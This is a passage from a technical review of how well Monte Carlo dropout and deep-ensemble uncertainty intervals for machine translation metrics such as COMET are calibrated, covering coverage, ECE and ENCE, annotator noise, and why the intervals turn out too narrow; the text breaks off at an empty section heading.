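Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, showed that intervals with random widths can easily pass a coverage test. They generated data whose true standard deviation varied from 0.1 to 1 and gave each example a stated standard deviation picked at random between 1 and 10. After recalibration with Kuleshov and colleagues' method, observed coverage matched the nominal levels almost perfectly, even though the stated standard deviations were unrelated to the true ones.

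Levi and colleagues proposed a stricter condition: among all items with a stated variance of σ², the mean squared error should be σ². To test it, they sort the items by stated uncertainty and divide them into *N* bins. In each bin, they compare the root of the mean stated variance (RMV) with the root mean squared error (RMSE). The expected normalised calibration error is

ENCE = (1/*N*) Σ |RMVⱼ − RMSEⱼ| / RMVⱼ.

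Intervals of constant width can still pass this test, because their single predicted variance may match the overall error. They therefore also report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the predicted uncertainties divided by their mean. This coefficient is zero when the width is constant.

The table applies these measures to the two-group example. The "random" column assigns the standard deviations 0.2 and 1.0 to translations regardless of group. All three columns use normal distributions.

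| Measure | Constant (0.72) | Matched (0.2 or 1.0) | Random (0.2 or 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 90% intervals | 88% | 90% | 76% |
| ECE | 0.12 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Mean predicted variance | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| NLL | 1.09 | 0.61 | 3.49 |
| CRPS | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Uncertainty-error correlation | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| ENCE | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

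The random widths have a better ECE than the constant one, even though their 90% intervals miss twice as many scores. The constant width does better on both the NLL and the CRPS.

*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* recommends the ENCE for practical use and reports that calibration measures give consistent results from about 500 to 1,000 samples with around ten bins. But *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) points out that large outliers can distort the ENCE.

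### Coverage within subgroups

Researchers can also compute coverage separately for groups of outputs, such as each language pair or sentences of similar length. In the two-group example, this would reveal the problem with constant-width intervals, which cover 100% of one group and 80% of the other. Zerva and Martins use this test to look for kinds of translation whose uncertainty the evaluator underestimates.

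Coverage measured on small groups is imprecise. With 100 independent items, the minimum that Zerva and Martins set for their bins, the measured coverage of perfectly calibrated 90% intervals will usually fall between 84% and 96%. The test can also only reveal problems in the groups that someone thought to check.

The groups should also depend only on what is known before the human score arrives, such as the source text or the predicted score. Suppose predictions vary around zero, and human scores vary around the predictions, each with a standard deviation of 1. Perfect 90% intervals then have 90% coverage at every predicted score. But they cover only 64% of translations with a human score of −2.8, because selecting for unusually low human scores also selects for large negative errors.

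### Noise in the human scores

Every measure that compares intervals with human scores treats those scores as the truth, so an annotator's inconsistency counts as the evaluator's error. In the earlier invented example, the average rating of many annotators differed from the evaluator's score with a standard deviation of 8 points, and single ratings varied around that average with a standard deviation of 15. Intervals that extend 13 points to either side are correct 90% intervals for the average of many annotators. If intervals for all the other levels come from the same standard deviation of 8, their results depend on the test:

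| Human score in the test | Coverage of the 90% intervals | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Average of many annotators | 90% | 0 |
| Average of three annotators | 74% | 0.12 |
| One annotator's rating | 56% | 0.22 |

The intervals are the same in each row. In a test against single ratings they would appear much too narrow, although they describe the average opinion correctly. Intervals that extend 28 points pass that test but are too wide for the average of many annotators, which they contain almost every time. When developers rescale intervals on direct assessment data, where many segments have at most one rating, they fit the widths partly to the annotators' noise, so a low ECE on such data doesn't show that the widths are right for the quality that many annotators would agree on.

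Annotator noise also weakens the uncertainty-error correlation. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both halves of the two-group example lowers the best possible correlation from 0.59 to 0.21. The evaluator's spread is as informative as before, but the noise accounts for much of the measured error. Correlations are therefore harder to compare across datasets with different annotation methods.

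Repeated ratings allow a partial correction. If *k* annotators rate each output independently, each with noise variance *s*², the noise in their average adds *s*²/*k* to the evaluator's mean squared error. Subtracting this gives the error against the average of many annotators. In the example with single ratings, 17² − 15² = 64, which gives the standard deviation of 8. Estimating *s*² requires two or more ratings for at least some outputs.

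## How often do the intervals contain the human score?

Without rescaling, the intervals contain the human score far less often than they should. In a test of the translation metric COMET, 90% intervals from Monte Carlo dropout contained the human score 24% of the time, and those from a deep ensemble 29%. Rescaling the intervals against held-out human scores helps, but the size of the improvement varies across published results.

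### A direct count on COMET

Zerva and Martins (2024) trained COMET on direct assessments from the WMT shared tasks of 2017 to 2019 and tested it on those from 2020, which cover nine language pairs into English and seven out of English. They built 90% intervals as UA-COMET does, from either 100 dropout passes or an ensemble of five models. They then counted how many human scores fell inside the intervals, pooling all language pairs.

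They repeated the count after recalibration. Following Glushkova and colleagues, they replaced each variance σ² with ασ² + β, choosing the constants α and β that minimise the expected calibration error (ECE) on held-out human scores.

| Method | Coverage of the original 90% intervals | Coverage after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 23.8% | 66.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 29.1% | 66.2% |

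A 90% interval should miss the human score one time in ten. The original dropout intervals missed it three times in four, and the recalibrated ones missed it one time in three. If the misses fall equally on both sides, the human score lies below the original dropout interval 38% of the time instead of 5%. In that case, the lower end is too unreliable to use as a worst-case estimate. The ensemble's five-point advantage disappears after recalibration.

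### How much too narrow are they?

If we assume that errors are normal and that their standard deviation is always *k* times the spread, we can estimate *k* from the coverage. Under this assumption, a 90% interval extends 1.64/*k* standard deviations of the error to either side. Dropout's 90% intervals contain 23.8% of the human scores, and a normal distribution has that much of its probability within 0.303 standard deviations of the mean, so *k* is about 5.4. The same calculation gives about 4.4 for the ensemble. With *k* at 5.4, the 50% intervals would contain 10% of the human scores, the 99% intervals would contain only 36%, and the ECE would be 0.38.

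The interval widths suggest a similar ratio. In the 2023 preprint of their study, Zerva and Martins report that the dropout intervals had an average width of 2.63 after they multiplied every width by about eight. The original widths therefore averaged about 0.33, which corresponds to a spread of 0.10 on the standardised scale. The same calculation gives a spread of 0.13 for the ensemble. Zerva and colleagues had found a mean squared error of about 0.415 for plain COMET on the 2020 data, so a typical error was about 0.64, or about six times the average dropout spread and five times the ensemble's.

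No single factor describes the problem well. If errors were normal and proportional to the spread, widening every interval 5.4 times for dropout and 4.4 times for the ensemble would bring coverage to 90%. Zerva and Martins needed factors of 8.1 for dropout and 7.0 for the ensemble. Some translations must therefore have errors much larger relative to their spread than the calculation assumes, and a common factor has to be large enough to cover most of those too.

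Noise in the direct assessments accounts for part of the gap. If noise made up three quarters of the mean squared error, the ratio would fall from 5.4 to 2.7 when measured against the average of many annotators, and the dropout intervals would contain that average 46% of the time. For coverage to reach 90%, noise would have to make up 97% of the mean squared error.

Coverage for dropout also depends on the dropout rate. If a higher rate made the spread 1.5 times larger, coverage would rise from 24% to about 35%. A developer could raise the rate until coverage reached 90%, but finding that rate would require human scores, as recalibration does.

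### Other translation metrics

Zerva and Martins repeated the test with BLEURT and two other metrics: UniTE, which has the same inputs as COMET, and COMET-QE, a version of COMET that works without a reference. In each case, coverage from dropout and ensembles was again far below 90%. They plot these results as bars, but they give exact values for the factor by which they had to widen the intervals to reach 90%:

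| Metric | Texts compared with the translation | Factor for dropout | Factor for the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | Source and reference | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| COMET-QE | Source | 15.0 | 11.8 |
| BLEURT | Reference | 38.7 | 13.9 |
| UniTE | Source and reference | 45.5 | 18.0 |

COMET's intervals were the least bad by this measure. UniTE also uses the source but needed a dropout factor more than five times as large, so access to the source doesn't explain the differences. The factor depends on the translations with the largest errors relative to their spread, and a minority with a spread close to zero can make it very large, so a factor of 45.5 doesn't mean that a typical UniTE interval is 45 times too narrow.

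For every metric, the ensemble needed a smaller factor than dropout. The order of the metrics may depend on training details. Zerva and Martins built all four metrics with COMET's software, on three different pretrained language models, so the official releases of BLEURT and UniTE might behave differently.

Giovannotti (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions*, tested intervals for translation scores on six other datasets, one per language pair. Giovannotti used conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out examples, and compared it with a simple baseline rather than with dropout or ensembles. The coverage figures for dropout and ensembles therefore come from metrics designed between 2020 and 2022 and from translations made in 2020. They may not hold for later metrics such as XCOMET, and evaluators of summaries or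 speech would need separate tests.

### The favourable results from 2021

Glushkova and colleagues had reached a much more favourable verdict three years earlier, also with COMET and the 2020 direct assessments. For each language pair, they compared the ECE after recalibration with that of the fixed-width baseline:

| Language pair | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | Fixed-width baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
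| English–Czech | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.036 |
| English–German | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.079 |
| English–Inuktitut | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.077 |
| English–Japanese | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| English–Polish | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.042 |
| English–Russian | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| English–Tamil | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| English–Chinese | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.090 |
| Chinese–English | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.059 |

Both methods had a lower ECE than the baseline on all nine pairs, averaging 0.017 for dropout and 0.018 for the ensemble, against 0.054 for the baseline. The uneven tuning may explain part of that gap, but it does not make the low values wrong. On average over the confidence levels, both methods' coverage was within about 2 percentage points of the stated level.

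Results were similar for the other kinds of human score. For error-based MQM scores on two language pairs, the ECE was 0.018 to 0.035 for the two methods, and 0.059 and 0.094 for the baseline. For HTER, which measures editing effort, the ECE on four language pairs was 0.017 to 0.040 for the two methods and 0.050 to 0.140 for the baseline.

A year later, Zerva and colleagues found equally low ECEs for direct assessments (0.016 and 0.019), but their MQM results varied more. Over three language pairs from the 2021 shared task, dropout had an ECE of 0.024, while the ensemble's 0.051 was barely better than the baseline's 0.055.

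### Two results that do not fit together

A low ECE can hide a large shortfall at the 90% level, but only up to a point. The earlier example with 70% coverage put the smallest possible ECE at 0.021. For any share *c* of human scores inside the 90% intervals, the same reasoning gives approximately

ECE ≥ (0.90 − *c*)² / 2.

For the recalibrated dropout intervals of Zerva and Martins, *c* is 0.666, so the ECE must be at least 0.027. For their ensemble intervals, the ECE must be at least 0.028. The highest ECEs that Glushkova and colleagues found on direct assessments were lower, at 0.024 for dropout and 0.026 for the ensemble, so the intervals in the two studies cannot be the same.

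The bound is very generous because it assumes that coverage is exactly right at all levels below 66% and above 90%, so the margin is less thin than it looks. In the earlier example with easy and hard translations, a constant width tuned to minimise the ECE gave 74% coverage at the 90% level and an ECE of 0.055, more than four times the bound for that coverage.

The choice of languages does not resolve the conflict either. Glushkova and colleagues tested nine pairs, eight of which are among the 16 in the later study, so the other eight in that study might have lowered coverage. But Zerva and colleagues also tested 16 pairs from the 2020 data, and by the same bound, their ECE values imply that average coverage at the 90% level was at least 72% for dropout and 70% for the ensemble. This comparison is slightly looser because Zerva and colleagues weighted each pair equally, whereas Zerva and Martins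 gave more weight to pairs with more segments.

The set-ups of the 2021 and 2024 studies differ in several ways:

| | Glushkova and colleagues | Zerva and Martins |
|---|---|---|
| Language pairs | 9 | 16 |
| Data for recalibration | Four fifths of the test data, separately for each pair | Repeated random samples, drawn equally from all pairs |
| Documents | No document in both recalibration and test data | Random split |
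| Human scores | Standardised again on the recalibration data | Standardised per annotator |
| Reported result | ECE over 100 levels, for each pair | Coverage at the 90% level, over all pairs |

The random split probably does not explain the lower coverage. If segments from one document end up on both sides of the split, the test data resemble the recalibration data more closely, which should improve coverage.

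### Is pooling the explanation?

A more plausible explanation is that Zerva and Martins recalibrated all language pairs together. If COMET's errors are larger relative to the spread in one language pair than in another, using the same two constants for both makes the intervals too narrow for the first and too wide for the second. Separate constants for each language pair avoid this. Minimising the ECE over the pooled data could improve calibration at the middle levels while worsening it at the 90% level.

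However, the differences between pairs seem too small to explain the 66% coverage. When Zerva and Martins widened all the original dropout intervals by the same factor to reach 90% coverage overall, coverage for individual pairs ranged from 81% for Tamil–English to 98% for English–Chinese. If errors within each pair are normal, the ratio of error to interval width is about 1.8 times as large for Tamil–English as for English–Chinese. For an equal mixture of two such pairs, minimising the ECE would leave the 90% intervals with about 87% coverage. Errors with heavier tails would lower this figure, but it would have to fall by about 21 points to reach 66%.

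Pooling looks even less likely to be the whole explanation given the results for another method in the same study, a version of COMET that predicts its own variance. With the common factor, this method's coverage was between 86% and 94% in every pair, so the pairs hardly differed. Yet recalibration lowered its overall coverage from 82% to 68%.

After recalibration, coverage for all four methods that assume a normal distribution is between 66.1% and 68.3%, although it originally ranged from 24% to 86%. A normal distribution has 68.3% of its probability within one standard deviation of the mean. The recalibrated figures would therefore make sense if recalibration had worked well but coverage had been measured with intervals of one standard deviation on each side instead of 1.64. With the full width, coverage for dropout would be about 89% if the errors were normal, in line with the low ECE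 values of the two earlier studies. This is a conjecture from the numbers alone, and it conflicts with the method description, which specifies 1.64. Zerva and Martins have published their code and data, so a rerun could test it.

The results conflict only for recalibrated intervals. The low ECE values of Glushkova and colleagues are not evidence that intervals are well calibrated without recalibration. Recalibrated 90% intervals could contain the human score anywhere from two thirds to nearly 90% of the time. Anyone who relies on 90% intervals has to measure their coverage directly, on human-scored translations from the language pair in question.

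## Why are the intervals too narrow?

The spread measures how much the versions of an evaluator disagree. It leaves out the noise in human ratings and the errors that all versions share, and for COMET these seem to be much larger than the disagreement. The number of ensemble members, the dropout rate and the assumption of a normal distribution also affect the width, but correcting them would still leave the intervals much too narrow.

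### What the spread leaves out

Let *q* be the true quality of a translation, meaning the average rating that many annotators would give it. The human score in a test is

*y* = *q* + ε,

where ε is rating noise. An ensemble member or dropout pass *m* gives the score

*ŷ*ₘ = *q* + *c* + *e*ₘ.

The shared error *c* is the same for every member but changes from one translation to the next, while *e*ₘ is the member's own error. Subtracting one member's score from another's cancels both *q* and *c*, so the spread estimates only the standard deviation of *e*ₘ. The gap between the human score and a member's score contains all three errors:

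*y* − *ŷ*ₘ = ε − *c* − *e*ₘ.

If the three are independent and have mean zero, their variances add.

In an invented example on the standardised scale, the standard deviations are 0.6 for rating noise, 0.3 for the shared error and 0.15 for each member's own error. The spread of the members' scores is then 0.15, so a nominal 90% interval extends 0.25 to either side. The gap between one member's score and the human score has a standard deviation of √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.0225) = 0.69, so an interval centred on that member's score contains about 28% of human scores. Centring the interval on the average of five members cuts the variance from their own errors to a fifth but raises coverage only to 29%.

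The interval around one member's score would contain the average score of a very large ensemble 90% of the time, but it would contain the true quality only 54% of the time, mainly because of the shared error. Rating noise is the main problem when predicting a single rating, since removing only the shared error would raise coverage of single ratings from 28% to just 31%.

The errors that ensemble members do not share are a small part of COMET's total error. On the 2020 direct assessments, the ensemble's average spread was about 0.13, and the square of that is roughly 4% of the mean squared error, which was about 0.415. Averaging five members should remove four fifths of that part and reduce the squared error by about 3%. The accuracy results of Glushkova and colleagues are close to this estimate. Over their nine language pairs, the correlation with human scores averaged 0.515 for plain COMET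 and 0.538 for the ensemble, and the share of the variance in human scores left unexplained fell by about 4%. The two calculations use different sets of languages, but in both, rating noise and shared error account for well over 90% of the squared error.

It is harder to say how much of the rest is noise, because most segments in these data have at most one rating. The results for HTER, which measures editing effort, suggest that noise is important. For English–German, the average dropout variance after rescaling was 0.325 for HTER, about half the 0.645 for direct assessments. Glushkova and colleagues suggest that HTER is less noisy because it is less subjective. The texts and evaluators also differed, so noise may not explain the whole difference.

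### Too few members?

Five scores give only a rough estimate of the spread, but UA-COMET's formula uses it as if it were exact. The usual correction replaces the normal distribution with Student's *t* distribution, which puts the 90% limits for five scores at 2.13 spreads from the mean instead of 1.64. An interval meant to contain the score of one more member must also allow for uncertainty in the mean, which widens it by a factor of √(1 + 1/5) = 1.10. Together, the two corrections make the interval about 1.4 times as wide.

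If errors are normally distributed, this correction would raise the coverage of the COMET ensemble's intervals from 29% to about 40%. Zerva and Martins had to widen the intervals by a factor of 7.0 to reach 90%. For 100 dropout passes, the same correction adds only about 1% to the width, yet the dropout intervals had even lower coverage than the ensemble's. Extra members or passes make the estimate of their own errors more precise but don't add the two missing parts.

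### Members that start alike and learn alike

Glushkova and colleagues built all five members of their COMET ensemble on the same pretrained multilingual language model, XLM-R, and trained them on direct assessments with the same settings for two passes through the data. They kept XLM-R fixed for the first 40% of the first pass, then adjusted it with a learning rate 30 times smaller than the one for the new layers on top. Only these new layers started from different random weights. If XLM-R represents a rare idiom badly, or if annotators consistently overrate fluent mistranslations, all five members are likely to make the same mistake.

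The finished models were also about equally accurate, with correlations of 0.612 ± 0.002 on the validation data. They were probably wrong about many of the same translations, because averaging them improved accuracy less than it should have if their errors were on different ones.

Chavare's crash study shows that ensemble members can share errors even without a common pretrained model or any rating noise. Chavare trained ten networks from scratch on 85 crashes from a physics simulation, which supplied the correct answers, to predict how a bumper moves. The test compared their predictions for one point on the bumper with its simulated positions in five other crashes. If errors are normally distributed, bands of two spreads to either side should contain about 95% of the positions, but they contained only 42%.

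Nine of the ensemble's ten members had nearly identical test errors, between 2.45% and 2.50%. In two of the five crashes, the members agreed so closely that the bands averaged 2.4 and 3.7 millimetres wide and contained 5% and 6% of the positions. In the other three, the tenth member, which had trained badly, disagreed with the rest. This widened the bands to 10–11 millimetres and raised coverage to 65–67%. Those three crashes also used steel thicker than the range Chavare gives for the designs, so unfamiliar inputs may have added to the disagreement. Five crashes are a small test, and successive positions in one crash are far from independent, but the narrow bands in the first two crashes fit the shared-error explanation well.

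### The dropout rate

For Monte Carlo dropout, the spread also depends on a rate that the developer usually sets by hand. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, calculated this dependence for a very simple network that adds up *K* weights and switches each one off with probability *r*. They trained it to predict a set of numbers with mean *ȳ*. Dropout should bring all the weights to the same value *w*, so the output has mean *wK*(1 − *r*) and variance *w*²*Kr*(1 − *r*) across passes. The expected squared distance from *ȳ* is smallest when

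*w* = *ȳ* / (*K*(1 − *r*) + *r*),

which makes the variance of the output

*Kr*(1 − *r*)*ȳ*² / (*K*(1 − *r*) + *r*)².

The formula for the variance includes the dropout rate, the size of the network and the mean of the data, but not the number of training examples or the noise in them.

Verdoja and Kyrki checked this with 500 weights and 3,200 training numbers whose mean was 10. The formula gives a variance of 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5. At the 0.2 rate, they measured 0.058 when the training numbers had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 when the standard deviation was 10. The noise variance was a hundred times larger in the second case, but the dropout variance was only about a third larger, and they attribute that increase to sampling.

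The correct uncertainty for the mean of 3,200 numbers is its standard error, which is 0.018 if the numbers have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.18 if they have a standard deviation of 10. At a rate of 0.2, the formula gives a dropout spread of 0.22 in both cases, which is twelve times too large for the first dataset and roughly right for the second, but only by coincidence. With 100 times as many numbers, both standard errors would fall to a tenth, while the dropout spread would stay the same. If the nominal 90% interval were used to predict single numbers, it would contain 29% of the first dataset and 3% of the second.

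A small design change can remove the spread. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a larger, non-linear network on noisy data whose average was 0.5 for every input. When the last layer had a bias, a constant that dropout does not affect, training set all the weights to zero and the bias to 0.5, so every pass gave the same score. Without the bias, the spread was constant at a given dropout rate and grew with that rate.

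A higher dropout rate, *r*, would widen COMET's intervals, but probably not enough. With the weights held fixed, the spread is proportional to √(*r*/(1 − *r*)). Under the earlier normal approximation, the typical error was 5.4 times the dropout spread. To increase the spread that much, the rate would have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.76, and the network may no longer learn properly at such a rate. In an experiment in *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, a network with four hidden layers began to underfit at a rate of 0.75 and did not converge at 0.9.

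Chavare's dropout network, which learned its own dropout rates, produced intervals that were too wide, unlike COMET's. They contained every position in the five test crashes, although the target was about 95%. They were almost twice as wide on average as the ensemble's, and the network's predictions were less accurate, with an average error of 4.5% against 2.9%. Dropout intervals can therefore be too wide or too narrow, depending on how the dropout rate relates to the errors.

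### The normal distribution

Dropping the normal assumption did not improve COMET's intervals. Glushkova and colleagues used a bootstrap method to take intervals directly from the 100 dropout scores. These intervals had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.018 over nine language pairs, compared with 0.017 for intervals that assumed a normal distribution. The difference means little because they used 20 confidence levels for the first figure and 100 for the second.

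Chebyshev's inequality also implies that the COMET spreads themselves must be too small. At least 90% of any distribution lies within 3.16 standard deviations of its mean. If the spread were the true standard deviation of the error, intervals based on 1.64 spreads would never need to be widened by a factor of more than 1.9 to reach 90% coverage. The COMET intervals needed factors of 7.0 and 8.1.

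### Does dropout sample from a Bayesian posterior?

If the Bayesian reading of dropout were correct, the shared error would not make the intervals too narrow. When the model and its prior assumptions are right, the true function behaves like one more draw from the exact posterior, so the error of the average is typically as large as the spread of the draws. In the invented example, the shared error would have a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.3, and a 90% interval around the average of many draws would contain the true quality 90% of the time. This argument depends on whether dropout passes resemble draws from the exact posterior.

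Ian Osband argued in a 2016 workshop paper that Monte Carlo dropout samples do not approximate a posterior, because a posterior should narrow as data accumulate and the dropout distribution need not. Verdoja and Kyrki extended his argument and corrected how he computed the best weights.

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agree that the problem exists when the dropout rate is fixed, and call it a "degeneracy". At a fixed rate, a network can reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, but it needs those weights to fit the data. They therefore learn the rate during training. The training objective has one term for the fit to the data and another that pushes the rate towards 0.5. The second term grows with layer size and is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, so with enough data the first term dominates and the rate falls towards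 zero.

Gal and colleagues tested this on points scattered around a straight line with a noise standard deviation of 1. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the learned dropout rates fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the spread across passes fell too. The network's separate estimate of the noise approached the correct value. Dropout can therefore respond to more data, but the experiment does not show that the spread shrinks fast enough. In ordinary linear regression, a thousand times more data would reduce the uncertainty in the line by about 97%. With the weights held fixed, the change in dropout rate would reduce the spread by only 18% to 50%, although changes in the weights may have reduced it further.

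*Deep Insights* proves that in linear regression with unlimited data, the best dropout rate is exactly zero if every input varies, because any dropout worsens the average fit. The approximate posterior then shrinks to a single point. But learning the rate from the training objective can also go wrong in the other direction. In one of the chapter's experiments, on a network with a high assumed noise level, the objective favoured a rate of 0.5 over no dropout, even though the network without dropout predicted the test data better. The problem disappeared with a thousand times as much data. One of the chapter's possible explanations is that the dropout rate is part of the model, so changing it changes the posterior that dropout is supposed to approximate, rather than bringing the approximation closer to a fixed posterior.

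Other objections concern the mathematics of the approximation. Dropout allows each weight only a few exact values, such as zero and its trained value, while the true posterior spreads probability over a continuous range. *Variational Bayesian dropout pitfalls and fixes* points out that the usual measure of distance between the two distributions is then undefined, so training cannot literally minimise it. Gal's chapter proposes making the distance finite by restricting the weights to the finite set of numbers a computer can represent.

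*Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) proves that the dropout objective is a lower bound on the training objectives of infinitely many models. Training with dropout therefore doesn't determine which model's uncertainty the spread of the Monte Carlo dropout predictions should represent.

The dropout distribution may also be too restricted to approximate a posterior well. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) shows that in a network with one hidden layer and no dropout on the inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input. The variance halfway between two groups of training examples therefore can't exceed the larger of the variances at the two groups, even though a posterior would often be wider in the gap. Applying dropout to the inputs removes the convexity but not the general difficulty. These theorems are for networks much shallower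 than COMET.

The fixed-rate version of Osband's objection applies to COMET because UA-COMET uses a dropout rate of 0.1 regardless of the amount of training data. Learning the rate would answer part of the objection, but the spread would still need to be checked against actual errors.

### Do deep ensembles average over the posterior?

Researchers also disagree about how ensembles relate to Bayesian methods. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented them as an alternative, but others see them as a practical approximation that averages over a few settings of the weights that each fit the data well, instead of over all plausible settings. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) describes ensembles as "approximating Bayesian diversity through multiple deterministic predictors". Independent training runs can end at very different solutions,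 whereas dropout only varies one trained network, so an ensemble may represent more of the plausible functions.

Ordinary training searches for a parameter setting that fits well, rather than sampling settings in proportion to their posterior probability. In linear regression with enough varied data, the squared error has a single minimum. Every ensemble member reaches it from any random start, so the spread is zero even though the posterior has some width. For example, five members that each estimate the mean of the same ten ratings, whose standard deviation is 15 points, all give the same answer. That answer has a standard error of 4.7 points, but the spread is still zero. Deep networks have many minima, so their members do differ, but how much they differ depends on the training procedure as well as on what the data leave uncertain.

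The older method of training each member on its own random sample of the data would make the five estimates of the average differ by about the right amount. But Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer point out in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such sampling provides no uncertainty beyond what comes from the observed data. If all ten ratings happened to be 70, every sample would contain only 70s, and the members would all give the same estimate despite the small amount of evidence. The paper proposes adding the output of a fixed random network to each member's output and training only the rest. Training then makes the members' outputs similar where the data constrain them, and their random differences remain elsewhere. This could increase the disagreement between evaluators on unfamiliar text, but it would not remove an error that comes from biased ratings, because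 every member learns that error from the training data.

### What a constant can and cannot restore

Rating noise is the easier part to add. In the invented example, adding its variance of 0.36 to the squared spread raises coverage of single ratings from 28% to 86%. The original methods include a noise term for this purpose, but UA-COMET omits it. A constant variance is still an approximation, since Zerva and colleagues expect noisier ratings for complex sentences that require background knowledge.

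The remaining four percentage points come from the shared error. If a developer estimates the constant from held-out human scores, it will also include the average size of the shared error, and coverage will reach 90%. For an interval around the true quality, the developer must add only the variance of the shared error, which is 0.09 in the example, and needs repeated ratings to separate it from the noise.

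Even then, the intervals can be too wide for some translations and too narrow for others. Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.1 on half of the translations and 0.41 on the other half, which gives the same average variance of 0.09. If the spread is 0.15 throughout, every interval extends 0.55 to either side. The intervals contain the true quality almost 100% of the time in the first half and 79% in the second. No calculation from the members' scores can correct this, because adding the same error to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged.

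## Are the widest intervals on the worst scores, and do methods trained on errors do better?

Intervals of the wrong width can still be useful if the widest ones belong to the translations whose scores are least accurate. This holds only weakly for Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. On direct assessments, the correlation between spread and error averages about 0.1 to 0.2 within a language pair. Neither method uses human scores to compute the spread, so neither can learn where the evaluator tends to be wrong. Several alternatives learn this from human scores and have much better coverage. Their correlation is usually higher too, although plain dropout has the higher correlation for some language pairs.

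### Spread and error in COMET

In 2021, Glushkova and colleagues measured the uncertainty-error correlation of COMET on three kinds of human score:

| Human score | Language pairs | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment | 9 | 0.015 to 0.284, average 0.156 | 0.068 to 0.477, average 0.206 |
| MQM | 2 | 0.309 and 0.409 | 0.257 and 0.336 |
| HTER | 4 | 0.173 to 0.475, average 0.352 | 0.216 to 0.498, average 0.375 |

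The ensemble's higher average on direct assessments comes from English–Chinese, where its correlation was 0.477 and dropout's was 0.064. Over the other eight pairs, both methods averaged about 0.17.

A year later, Zerva and colleagues found lower average correlations over 16 language pairs, 0.106 for dropout and 0.134 for the ensemble. For translations into English, both were about 0.05. If errors are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.106 means a translation whose spread is one standard deviation above average has an error about 8% larger than average. An editor who checked the widest intervals first would find large errors only slightly more often than one who checked at random.

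Noise in the direct assessments explains part of this. With the more careful MQM scores for the same shared task, dropout's correlation rose from 0.284 to 0.409 for English–German and from 0.109 to 0.309 for Chinese–English, even though COMET was still trained on direct assessments. The correlation also depended on the reference translation. For English–German, it was 0.409 and 0.400 with two independently written references, but 0.275 with a third that paraphrased the first as heavily as possible.

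### How pooling changes the correlation

Zerva and Martins computed the correlation over all 16 language pairs together and got even lower values for COMET: 0.04 for dropout and 0.07 for the ensemble. A pooled correlation reflects differences between language pairs as well as differences within them. Suppose two language pairs of equal size each have a correlation of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for the size of the error and 0.03 for the spread. The average error is 0.4 in the first pair and 0.6 in the second, and the average spread is 0.11 in the first and 0.09 in the second. The pair with the larger errors has the narrower intervals, so the pooled correlation falls to 0.11. If the average spreads were swapped, it would be 0.26.

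COMET's dropout intervals do not seem to be wider where its errors are larger. In Zerva and colleagues' data, plain COMET's mean squared error was about 0.53 for translations into English and 0.29 for translations out of English, so typical errors were about 36% larger into English. When Zerva and Martins widened all the dropout intervals by the same factor, coverage averaged 85% into English and 96% out of English. If errors are normally distributed, the dropout spread must have been about 7% smaller into English. By the same calculation, the ensemble's spread was about 9% larger into English, still far less than the 36% difference in errors.

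The pooled figure is relevant to a company that sorts translations from many languages into one queue for its editors, but a company with a separate queue for each language should look at the figures for its own language pairs.

### Finding the worst translations

Glushkova and colleagues ran a more practical test, using COMET without a human reference to search for the worst 2% of English–German translations. The test set had 5,049 translated segments from nine systems, so the target was about 100. They ranked the translations by the average MQM penalty from three annotators, divided by the number of words in the translation. Without that division, a long translation with many minor errors could rank as worse than a short one that makes no sense. At least five of the 20 worst translations by this measure were versions of one headline, "Vulnerable Dems air impeachment concerns to Pelosi",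 in which several systems mistook the verb "air" for a noun.

COMET needs a reference, so the researchers gave it a translation by PRISM, a multilingual translation model that was not among the nine systems. They then ranked the segments by COMET's plain score, by the mean of the dropout passes, and by the probability that the true quality lies below a threshold *t*:

P(quality ≤ *t*) = Φ((*t* − μ̂)/σ̂).

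Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They chose *t* on separate data so that the ranking found as many of the worst segments as possible.

Ranking translations by this probability can put one with a better score ahead of one with a worse score. Suppose *t* is −1.5. A translation with a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 0.5 has a 0.03% probability of falling below the threshold, while one with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.9 has a 1.3% probability. The second translation goes to the editor first because its higher score is less certain.

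On longer lists, the probability found more of the worst segments than either the plain score or the mean of the dropout passes, so its gain did not come merely from averaging 100 scores. Its advantage in the share of bad segments found shrank as the researchers widened the target from the worst 1% to the worst 20%. The test covers only dropout and one language pair, and it contains fewer than 100 independent cases because several of the worst segments translate the same sentence. It shows that a spread with a modest correlation can improve a ranking when combined with the score.

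### Four ways to learn the size of the error

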